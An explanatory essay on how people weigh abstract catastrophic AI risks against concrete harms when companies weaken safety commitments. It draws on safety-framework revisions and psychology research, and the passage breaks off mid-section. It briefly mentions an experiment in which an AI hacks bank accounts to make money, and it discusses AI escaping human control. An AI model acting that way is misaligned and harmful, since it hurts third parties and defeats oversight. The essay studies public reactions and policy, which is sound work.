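# How the public and political actors weigh abstract and concrete harms in AI safety policy

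## What counts as a rollback, and what makes a harm abstract or concrete

AI safety policy consists of the laws, rules and voluntary promises through which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence from harming people. For example, a chatbot may encourage a particular teenager to hurt himself, and a more capable system may help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers use the term existential risk for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

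Many AI safety promises are only a few years old, and some of the companies and governments that made them have already weakened them. Weakening a promise may slightly raise the chance of a disaster with no identifiable victim, or it may risk injury to an identifiable person from an identifiable product. Do the public and politicians care less about the disaster than about the injury, even when they accept that the expected harm is the same? Company safety policies deal mostly with disasters, so if people discount that kind of harm, a company can loosen its policy with little political backlash.

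No published experiment appears to have directly tested how people judge an AI safety rollback. Any answer has to draw on related evidence, such as general psychology research, opinion polls and voting records. That evidence is easy to misread unless a few terms keep the same meaning throughout.

### Commitments and rollbacks

A safety commitment is a public pledge by a company or government to do or refrain from something to reduce harm from AI. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how company policies change, Zhu (2026) counted as a safety commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may".

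Most corporate commitments are in documents called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, sets the level at which it becomes a concern, promises to test for it, and says what will happen if a model reaches that level. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, and sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour by AI models, and many of the measures are voluntary, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still write the contents.

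A rollback is a decision by a company or government to withdraw, weaken or delay a safety commitment or rule it had adopted. Some rollbacks are obvious. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards fall short, the US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union postponed some of its AI rules. Other rollbacks are changes in wording that are easy to miss. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as research progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the later text refers only to "historical rates" and no longer gives a number. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but Zhu found that only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained in the next version.

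Breaking a commitment differs from rolling it back. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher describes how xAI ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. The written rule did not change, but in Gallagher's account xAI ignored it, which makes this an unmet commitment rather than a rollback.

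Calling a change a rollback also doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. A company may learn that it set a threshold badly, or it may simplify the public text while tightening what its staff do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point and adds that, without a change log or a stated reason, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. A rollback can therefore raise the danger a great deal, slightly or not at all, and people who disagree about a rollback may be disagreeing about how much it raises the danger.

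### How common weakened and unmet commitments are

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger line. OpenAI's revised framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies had also reversed earlier bans on military use of their models.

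The institute that assessed the companies has also long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the institute's approach penalises open models, which customers can adapt. These objections matter for the letter grades, none of which was above a C+, because the grades depend on the reviewers' judgement. They matter much less for the pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

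Zhu did so line by line for twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. On its own, that figure makes the revisions look worse than they were, because they also added 173 new commitments. Counting those, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the coding, and no second human checked it independently. By Zhu's strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings in their own accounts of what had changed, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

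Unmet commitments are harder to count. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed up to eight voluntary commitments the White House launched in 2023. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on evidence the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model.

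A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish any, and a company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Some scores are also inflated, because the eight companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking. The 53.3% is best read as a measure of the public evidence that companies kept their promises. It doesn't measure how often they broke or rolled back those promises.

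### Five differences between abstract and concrete harms

An abstract harm is uncertain, distant or spread over many people, and nobody can name its victims in advance. A concrete harm has already happened or is easy to picture, and it falls on identifiable people. The Future of Life Institute covers an example of each in the same index. The death of Adam Raine is a concrete harm, and his family has sued OpenAI over it, alleging that the company removed safeguards over time. The harm from a weakened pause pledge is abstract, because the change may make some future catastrophe slightly more likely.

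Most people would call Raine's death concrete and the catastrophe abstract. But the two differ in at least five ways, so a researcher who compared reactions to them could not tell which difference mattered.

Concrete and abstract harms can differ in probability. Raine's death has already happened, whereas the catastrophe may never happen. They can also differ in how soon they would occur, which is separate from how likely they are. A cyberattack using a newly released model might be unlikely but, if it happens, could happen next week.

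The number of people a harm affects is separate from whether anyone can identify them, though the two are easy to confuse because the people in a large group are usually anonymous. For example, a company could have a list of all the thousands of subscribers whom a faulty product will expose. A medical chatbot could be bound to misadvise just one person next year, and nobody would know who.

The fifth respect is whether investigators can attribute a harm to a particular product, decision or company. They can do this for many concrete harms, but not all. The Future of Life Institute recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced questions about his company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. The reported deaths are a concrete harm, but Amodei conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, so he could not trace what part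 it had played. The institute also lists harms that are hard to attribute but not distant in time, such as damage to education and to users' ability to think for themselves.

People can disagree about what caused a harm even when the story is simple. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read a short invented case in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. They assigned more causality and blame to the AI than to the user. The case included no third party, such as a developer who had recently loosened a safeguard. To blame a rollback, people would have to trace the harm back to the developer's decision, and they may stop before they reach it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment in which participants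 attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. If that pattern is general, a death could be clearly traceable to a product without the public blaming the decision that made the product less safe.

### Separating discounting from disbelief

Two people can both shrug at a rollback for quite different reasons. One doubts the danger, and the other believes in it but does not much mind. A simple formula keeps them apart:

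judged badness = w × p × m

Here p is how likely a person thinks the harm is, and m is how large they think it would be, for example in deaths. The weight w is how much each expected death from that kind of harm counts for them. A person discounts a harm when they give it a lower w than another harm they consider equally likely and equally large. The formula is a way to keep these three factors separate, and it does not assume that anyone multiplies numbers in their head.

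Suppose that rollback A adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, while rollback B will kill about 100 users of one product. Expected deaths are the probability times the number who would die, which gives 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 for A and 1 × 100 = 100 for B. Suppose also that three people accept the figures for B and give it a weight of 1, so each scores B at 100, but they have different views of A.

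| Respondent | Believed chance of A's accident | Expected deaths from A | Weight on A | Judged badness of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the figures, minds less | 0.1% | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Doubts the figures | 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Fears more, minds much less | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

The respondent who doubts the figures is the most dismissive of A but does not discount it. He disagrees about a fact, and good evidence that the chance is 0.1% should change his mind. The same evidence would not change the score of the respondent who gave A 40, because she already accepts that figure. The respondent who scored A at 100 appears even-handed but discounts A more than anyone else does, and an inflated fear of A happens to cancel out the discount. So neither a low score for an abstract harm nor an equal score shows whether a respondent is discounting it.

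A weight below 1 need not be an error either. Someone might reasonably condemn the company behind B more harshly for the same expected toll, because it goes ahead knowing that people will die, while the company behind A takes a risk that will almost certainly lead to no deaths. Someone else might give A a weight above 1, because 100,000 deaths at once could break a society in a way that 100 deaths would not. The formula combines all such reasons into w, so it can show where people disagree but not why. To find out why, an experimenter would have to hold expected deaths equal and vary one factor at a time, such as whether investigators could ever link the deaths to the product.

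### What surveys, experiments and behaviour can each show

Researchers use surveys to record what people report when asked, and they can ask about probability separately. In the questionnaire for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants, chosen at random, read a scenario, named something that could go wrong and rated how likely it was. They then described a possible consequence and rated how likely that would be if the problem occurred. This is an attempt to measure p, but participants answered on a five-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". On that scale 0.1% and 0.01% are both "very unlikely", so the answers would not show the tenfold disagreement in the example above.

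Surveys of worry or support also don't measure salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low compared with others.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different texts so they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. This is the best available tool for isolating w, but it works only if respondents accept the probabilities in the text. A vivid description of a victim may well raise p along with w, so researchers have to ask what respondents believed after reading. Even then, they are measuring reactions to an invented case, and respondents bear no consequences for their answers.

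Voting, protesting or cancelling a subscription takes some effort or sacrifice, but it is hard to tell from such behaviour which of the five differences people are responding to. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the roughly 300 people who joined a London protest over AI extinction risk in February 2026 with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The post treats the gap as evidence that extinction is a weak opening message. It may be, but signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the petitioners had one local project to stop, which they did stop. Any of the five differences, or none of them, could explain the gap.

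A lack of reaction is even harder to interpret. When nobody protests a rollback, people may have weighed the harm and discounted it, or thought it unlikely. They may also never have heard of the rollback, since Zhu found many weakenings that developers had not clearly announced.

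## What psychology predicts about abstract and concrete harms

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people might care less about an abstract harm than about a concrete one. Some would lower the weight people give to each expected death (discounting, as defined above), while others would change how likely people think the harm is. Most of the experiments are about charitable giving and none are about AI, so even a well-established result would apply to AI policy only by analogy. Several of the best-known results have also turned out to be weaker than they first appeared.

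### Identified and statistical victims

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a particular person more than "statistical" victims, the anonymous members of a group at risk. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to it in 1968. A standard example is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that this money could have saved hundreds of children if donors had spent it on preventive health care.

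A case like Jessica's mixes several differences. Earlier work by Jenni and Loewenstein listed four possible causes of the effect. Identified victims are more vivid, and their plight is certain. People also judge their cases after the event, when blame is easier to assign. Finally, an identified victim is the whole of their own group, so one rescue saves 100% of it. Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for the last explanation.

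Small and Loewenstein suspected that identifying a victim matters in itself, so they varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students each started with $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody ever learned who their partner was. Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn their partner and $2.12 when they had not. The share who gave at least half was also higher when the partner had already been drawn (46.1% versus 18.9%), though about the same share gave nothing in both conditions. One weakness is that the students came in groups of ten and everyone in a group received the same version, so the experiment had fewer independent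 observations than its 76 participants suggest.

A field experiment then tested the idea on 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh. They each received $5 for filling in a survey and were asked to donate some of it to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. Everyone read a letter about the same four families. When the letter said the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, 69.5% of people donated and the average gift was $2.93. When the charity had not yet chosen, 56.9% donated and the average gift was $2.33. Both differences are right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05).

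These two experiments come unusually close to measuring w, the weight in the earlier formula, because in both versions someone certainly needed help, the number of people in need was the same, and donors learned nothing extra about the person they were helping.

When an AI company weakens a safeguard, nobody knows which users the change will hurt. The future victims of a faulty chatbot are as undetermined at that point as the victims of a future catastrophe. Identification can affect the public's reaction only later, when a family such as Adam Raine's comes forward. If the effect is real, the public should react strongly to injuries and weakly to safeguard rollbacks, whichever kind of harm the rollbacks risk.

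In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether people become more consistent once they know that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the first of four experiments, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 and then read an appeal from the charity Save the Children. One version had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. The other gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. Half of the participants read a short lesson about the effect before they read the appeal.

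| | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made donors more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a further experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia significantly less than people who had answered questions about their feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim and does not create any for statistical victims. If people respond to AI in the same way, a campaigner who explains that the public neglects catastrophic risk might only make the audience care less about Raine.

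This comparison is much less controlled than the one between families already chosen and families yet to be chosen. Unlike the statistics, Rokia is one person with a face, and a donor may reasonably think that $5 will help her more noticeably than it will help three million Zambians. Participants' reports also fit the theory poorly, because those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

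Later research has found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 studies in their meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect*, and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the amount of help given. This means that identifying a victim accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in help. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as when an appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

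Maier and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on even that small average. They reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Their corrected estimate of the correlation was 0.002. They also tried to replicate the Rokia research and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and reports that the effect explained 0% of the variation, with a confidence interval extending up to 0.3%.

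An effect that averages near zero can still appear in some circumstances. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified than to unidentified recipients, while people in a positive mood showed no such preference. Stronger emotion also doesn't reliably lead to action. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made participants more emotional but not more willing to donate. A news story about an injured teenager could likewise distress many readers without changing their views on AI policy.

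*The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes work on decisions that are closer to policy than donations are. Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) found that physicians were more likely to recommend extra low-cost tests and in-person visits when considering an individual patient than when making policy for patients in general. However, physicians owe a particular duty to the patient in front of them, and a legislator writing an AI bill has no such patient.

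Small and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. A rollback usually has an identified wrongdoer, because the company's name is on the document, even when nobody can name a victim. So even if the identifiable victim effect were strong, people would not necessarily be indifferent to rollbacks.

### Very large numbers

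The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for the way feeling fades as people turn from one victim to many. In its simplest form, the claim is that concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that concern grows with the square root of the number. Rollbacks A and B from the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths and about 100 certain deaths, have the same expected toll, but the scores now come apart:

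concern about A = 0.001 × √100,000 ≈ 0.32

concern about B = 1 × √100 = 10

B now seems about 32 times worse to the person, even though they accept every figure. Insensitivity to numbers would therefore produce real discounting, most severely of the catastrophes that company safety frameworks mostly address.

In one of the best-known demonstrations, an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), participants preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000, as Ziano, Xiao and colleagues describe it in *Numbing or sensitization*. Those 4,500 lives are 41% of the smaller group and under 2% of the larger one. The usual explanation, which Small and colleagues give, is that few people have any sense of whether 4,500 lives is a lot, but anyone can see that 41% is a large share. Ziano and colleagues set out to replicate the research, and the question in their title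 is a good reason not to treat the effect as settled.

If people respond to proportions, as this finding suggests, extinction ought to alarm them more than any other disaster, because it would kill 100% of humanity. A disaster that killed 100,000 people scattered across the world might barely register, because they would be a tiny share of humanity. But a rollback seldom involves a direct choice between extinction and survival. It changes the probability of extinction slightly, say from 1% to 1.1%, and a tenth of a percentage point looks small on the same scale that makes 41% look large. Someone could therefore find extinction horrifying and still be unmoved by a decision that makes it a little more likely.

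### Distance and abstract thinking

Construal level theory offers a more general account. It holds that people think about things more abstractly when they seem distant, whether in time, in space, because they happen to people unlike oneself, or because they are unlikely. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks of celebrating the couple's love, but the day before thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. A catastrophe from a future AI system seems distant in at least two of these ways, so writers on risk can easily use the theory to explain why the prospect stirs little emotion.

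The theory uses "abstract" differently, to describe a way of thinking rather than a kind of harm. Thinking about a harm abstractly doesn't necessarily make it seem less bad. A person who dwells on the purpose of a safety pledge might take its withdrawal more seriously than one who dwells on its wording. To conclude from the theory that people discount distant harms, one has to show both that distance makes their thinking more abstract and that more abstract thinking makes them care less.

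Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested the link between distance and abstract thinking in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. Seventy-eight laboratories collected usable data from 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of each everyday action, one giving its purpose and the other how it is done. Locking a door, for example, can be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". Researchers randomly varied whether the actions were close or distant, for instance by asking participants to imagine them happening tomorrow or next year. The table gives the differences between the close and distant conditions, measured in standard deviations, where a positive number supports the theory.

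| Type of distance | Original study | Replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | None replicated directly | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social distance | None replicated directly | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

Only distance in time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was about a tenth of the original size. Participants who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than those who imagined a nearer time. Social distance appeared to have the opposite of the predicted effect because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering, and people describe those close to them in flattering terms. The effect vanished when Calderon and colleagues allowed for this.

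In separate checks, participants rated the distant versions as much more distant than the close ones, so weak manipulations do not explain the results. A more serious limitation is that the results rely on a single questionnaire, which captures only one aspect of abstract thinking. The participants were also mostly young women, with an average age of 21.6, but the effects did not vary noticeably between countries.

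Other researchers drew 20 published studies at random from the literature, rather than relying on one questionnaire, and repeated each with two and a half times the original number of participants. Nineteen failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk. An abstract gives little detail to check, but its result agrees with that of the larger project. These findings don't show that people care equally about near and distant harms, but anyone who claims that people care more about one than the other will need direct evidence, because construal level theory can no longer supply it.

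### How easily examples come to mind

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, most participants thought that certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third. The reverse is true of these letters, but words that begin with them are easier to think of. The heuristic often works, because common events tend to be memorable, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

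News coverage is one such thing, because the media tend to portray identified victims with vivid details that make their stories more emotional and memorable (Small, 2010). A reader who has followed the Raine case can recall it at once when asked whether chatbots are dangerous, but nobody can recall a catastrophe caused by an AI system that escaped human control, because none has happened. The heuristic would therefore lead people to think such a catastrophe less likely, which would fit the survey finding that respondents rate existential risks from AI as less probable than present harms but about as grave.

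Availability affects p but not w, so a person who ignores a rollback because no example comes to mind is not discounting the harm. Availability can also raise p. Films about hostile machines make an AI disaster easy for many people to imagine, and one widely reported near miss could do so more effectively. Availability may also lead people to focus on the wrong catastrophe, making a robot uprising seem more likely than an engineered disease because they have seen more robot uprisings on screen.

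*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* reports that identifying a recipient increased donations mainly because people could picture the recipient more clearly and therefore felt more sympathy. The first study used hypothetical donations, so the finding needs some caution, but it suggests that a vivid victim in a story about AI could raise w as well as p.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change looks like a natural test of these ideas, because people have had decades to react to a large danger with uncertain, widespread effects. According to an older argument, the public neglects it because the worst consequences seem to belong to the future, to other countries and to other people. Campaigners who accept this argument try to show people how climate change affects them now, where they live. If the argument were right, the public should neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe even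 more, because that risk has no visible evidence comparable to melting glaciers.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed and colleagues, 2023) disputes this argument. It maintains that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them, and that seeing it as distant does not necessarily keep people from acting. On this view, the public's sense of distance cannot explain governments' slow progress. Voters may believe in the danger and care about it, yet object to the cost of a particular measure or doubt that their own country's efforts will make a difference.

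The same explanations could apply to AI. A voter who accepts a rollback might care about catastrophe but expect a rival company or country to go ahead anyway. Weak opposition to AI rollbacks would then be no better evidence of discounting than slow climate policy is.

However, this comparison is only partly reassuring for people who worry about AI catastrophe. Climate change has had time to produce heatwaves and floods that people can see, which may be why so many now regard it as close. For loss of control over AI, the equivalent experience might arrive only when it is too late to act. Still, climate change undermines the assumption that the public will treat a danger as remote just because experts describe its worst effects as uncertain and long-term.

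### When giving abstract harms less weight is a mistake

Even if psychologists had shown that people discount abstract harms, that would not prove people are wrong to do so. Small and colleagues make a related point about charity. A donor who gives more to Rokia than to statistical victims is inconsistent, but because there is no correct amount to give, we can't tell from the inconsistency alone whether the donor gives Rokia too much or the others too little.

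The philosopher Huw Price defends a more demanding standard for dangers on the scale of extinction. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A simple version of the reasoning, which Price does not spell out in symbols, says that a danger deserves a precaution when

p × m > c

where p and m are the danger's probability and death toll, as before, and c is the cost of the precaution, measured in lives. Dividing by m gives p > c/m, so the bar falls as the harm grows. If the precaution removes the danger and costs the equivalent of one life, then a danger to 100 people is worth acting on above 1%, and a danger to 100,000 people above 0.001%.

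Price derives the principle from how institutions treat mistakes. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one may kill the patient. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the side whose error would do more damage carries the heavier burden of proof. If a danger from AI could kill eight billion people, Price argues, those who want to dismiss it must be extremely confident that it isn't real, rather than just show that it probably isn't.

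He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, whose editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. They described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering, contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks, and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. A week later, the *Washington Post* published similar criticism, describing the danger as purely hypothetical and derived from thought experiments.

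Critics of this kind may think that the probability p is very low, or that attention is scarce and discrimination or fraud by existing systems should come first. Price answers that regulation has to deal with both kinds of harm and that decisions made now may constrain later ones. That is a good answer for a legislature that can pass two laws, but a weaker one for a regulator with the staff to investigate only one complaint.

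One argument for giving speculative harms less weight is that nobody can check them. When an airline estimates its accident rate, later flights will confirm or correct the figure. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction can't be tested until it is too late for the result to be useful. If unverifiable harms counted in full, anyone could win an argument by imagining a bigger disaster. Under the formula above, a one-in-eight-billion chance of killing eight billion people would justify the same precaution as one certain death, and almost any imagined threat could be considered at least that likely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss.

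Price replies that decision-makers often have to use rough and contested probabilities. The space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 with its crew of seven, had not been tested in large statistical trials either. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the rate at about one in 100. NASA would still have had to decide whether to launch if it had refused to choose a number. Price accepts that the worry about Pascal's mugging is reasonable in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

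Price's reply about *Challenger* is stronger than his reply about Pascal's mugging. He is right that a lack of statistics doesn't justify setting a probability at zero. But when he says that the probabilities for AI are far from tiny, he relies on estimates that the critics consider uncheckable, so the size of those estimates won't persuade them. He also concedes that leading figures in the field disagree, and that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they predicted would fail, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built.

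The better response to weak evidence is to lower the probability, p, and leave the weight, w, unchanged. Suppose an expert puts the chance of some disaster at 1%, and a listener cuts this to 0.1% because the expert's methods are untested. The listener has now allowed for the weak evidence. If she also gives each expected death a tenth of the usual weight because the harm is speculative, she has discounted the harm a hundredfold because of one objection. This double counting is a mistake even by her own standards, and it would be easy to make without noticing.

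Price's principle has limits when applied to a rollback. It gives outsiders a strong reason to examine a weakened safeguard against catastrophe, but the change may add almost nothing to the danger. Precautions also have drawbacks, including the benefits people lose when a useful product arrives late. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, so even this low limit allows some risk.

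Some parts of a speculative harm can be checked. No experiment can test whether AI will cause human extinction, but evaluators can test whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and outsiders can see whether a company has stopped promising to run that test. People who put less trust in forecasts of catastrophe because they are hard to verify therefore have a particular reason to object when a company drops the measurements that would make them easier to verify.

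## How intent and broken commitments affect blame in experiments

When people judge a rollback, they judge the company or government behind it as well as the harm. They may ask why it changed course, whether it knew the danger, and whether it had promised to do otherwise. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have run experiments on all of these questions. Those experiments were about chairmen, carmakers and presidents, so applying the results to AI rollbacks is an inference.

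### Harm that a decision-maker foresees

When a company weakens a safeguard, the added danger is usually a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) tested whether people regard side effects as intentional. He gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The other version is almost identical, but the programme helps the environment.

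Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on another 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing but not caring that this will put the men in the enemy's line of fire (or, in the other version, take them out of it). Similarly, 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the rescue intentional. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference may lead people to call the bad side effects intentional.

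In the chairman experiment, the chairman has the same motive in both versions and only the side effect changes. The results suggest that a company can't expect people to excuse a foreseen harm just because it was aiming at something else. Because his motive doesn't vary, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have blamed the chairman less if he had started the programme to save the company from a ruthless competitor.

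The harm is abstract in one story and concrete in the other. The chairman's programme has no identifiable victims, whereas the lieutenant sends a particular squad into gunfire and some of its men die. If people cared little about harms without identifiable victims, fewer might have said that the chairman acted intentionally, but the proportions were about the same for both men. This is only weak evidence, because the samples were small, the stories differ in many other ways, and calling a harm intentional is not the same as calling it serious. Knobe also combined the blame scores from the two experiments, so they can't be used to compare blame for the two harms.

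Two features of the chairman story make it a poor guide to how people judge safety rollbacks. The vice-president says that the programme will harm the environment, while a weakened safeguard may only make a disaster slightly more likely. The chairman also says that he doesn't care about the harm. No AI company introduces a weaker safety policy that way, and people might be more forgiving of a company that says it is worried about the danger but goes ahead anyway.

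### Companies that weigh safety against cost

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and are added to compensation. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), the award was so large partly because General Motors had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of changing the design.

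Economists usually think that a company should compare risks with the cost of reducing them. Government agencies do this when they set safety standards, and a company that never does it will spend too much on some dangers and too little on others. Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for making this comparison. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. Even a sound analysis showing that the safety improvement was not worth its cost did not protect the company.

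Participants also imposed larger penalties on companies that had put a higher value on safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. A carmaker that values a life at $6 million when it decides against a repair shows more concern for its customers than one that uses $3 million, but it also gives jurors a higher number to start from when they choose a penalty.

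MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the main result should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had used a similar analysis to decide against an eleven-dollar safety change to each car. Some of Viscusi's participants may have remembered that case, or at least the idea of a company putting a price on its customers' lives. Another possible explanation is that jurors dislike rich defendants, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Hans that found no support for this. The jurors Hans studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

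Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* describes a later experiment in which mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost. The size of the award depended on how the company's lawyers presented the economic analysis at trial. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accuses Viscusi and other scholars of error and overreaching in their 2002 book of punitive damages experiments. The 2000 experiment also differed from a real trial because people answered a survey on their own, while real jurors hear both sides for days, have to persuade each other, and reach a verdict that costs somebody money.

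If the result holds, it has at least two possible explanations, with different implications for AI. People may object to a company that knew about a danger and went ahead. In that case, an AI company that published a careful risk assessment and then dropped a safeguard might be blamed more than if it had never assessed the risk, because the assessment would show that it knew. Alternatively, people may object to trading lives for money. Publishing risk assessments would then not add to the blame, provided that the company didn't cite cost as its reason for dropping the safeguard.

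Viscusi's participants read about a car accident that had already happened, so they were judging a concrete harm. People who hear about a rollback usually have to judge it before anyone has been hurt. An analysis that puts the added risk at 0.1% may sound reassuring at that point, but could look damning after a disaster.

### Blame for harm caused by AI systems

An AI company may have a defence that a carmaker lacks, because people may blame the AI system. In the bank-hacking experiment described earlier, participants blamed the AI more than the user, but the story had no developer. Another experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* added a developer, and its 159 participants each read one of two versions.

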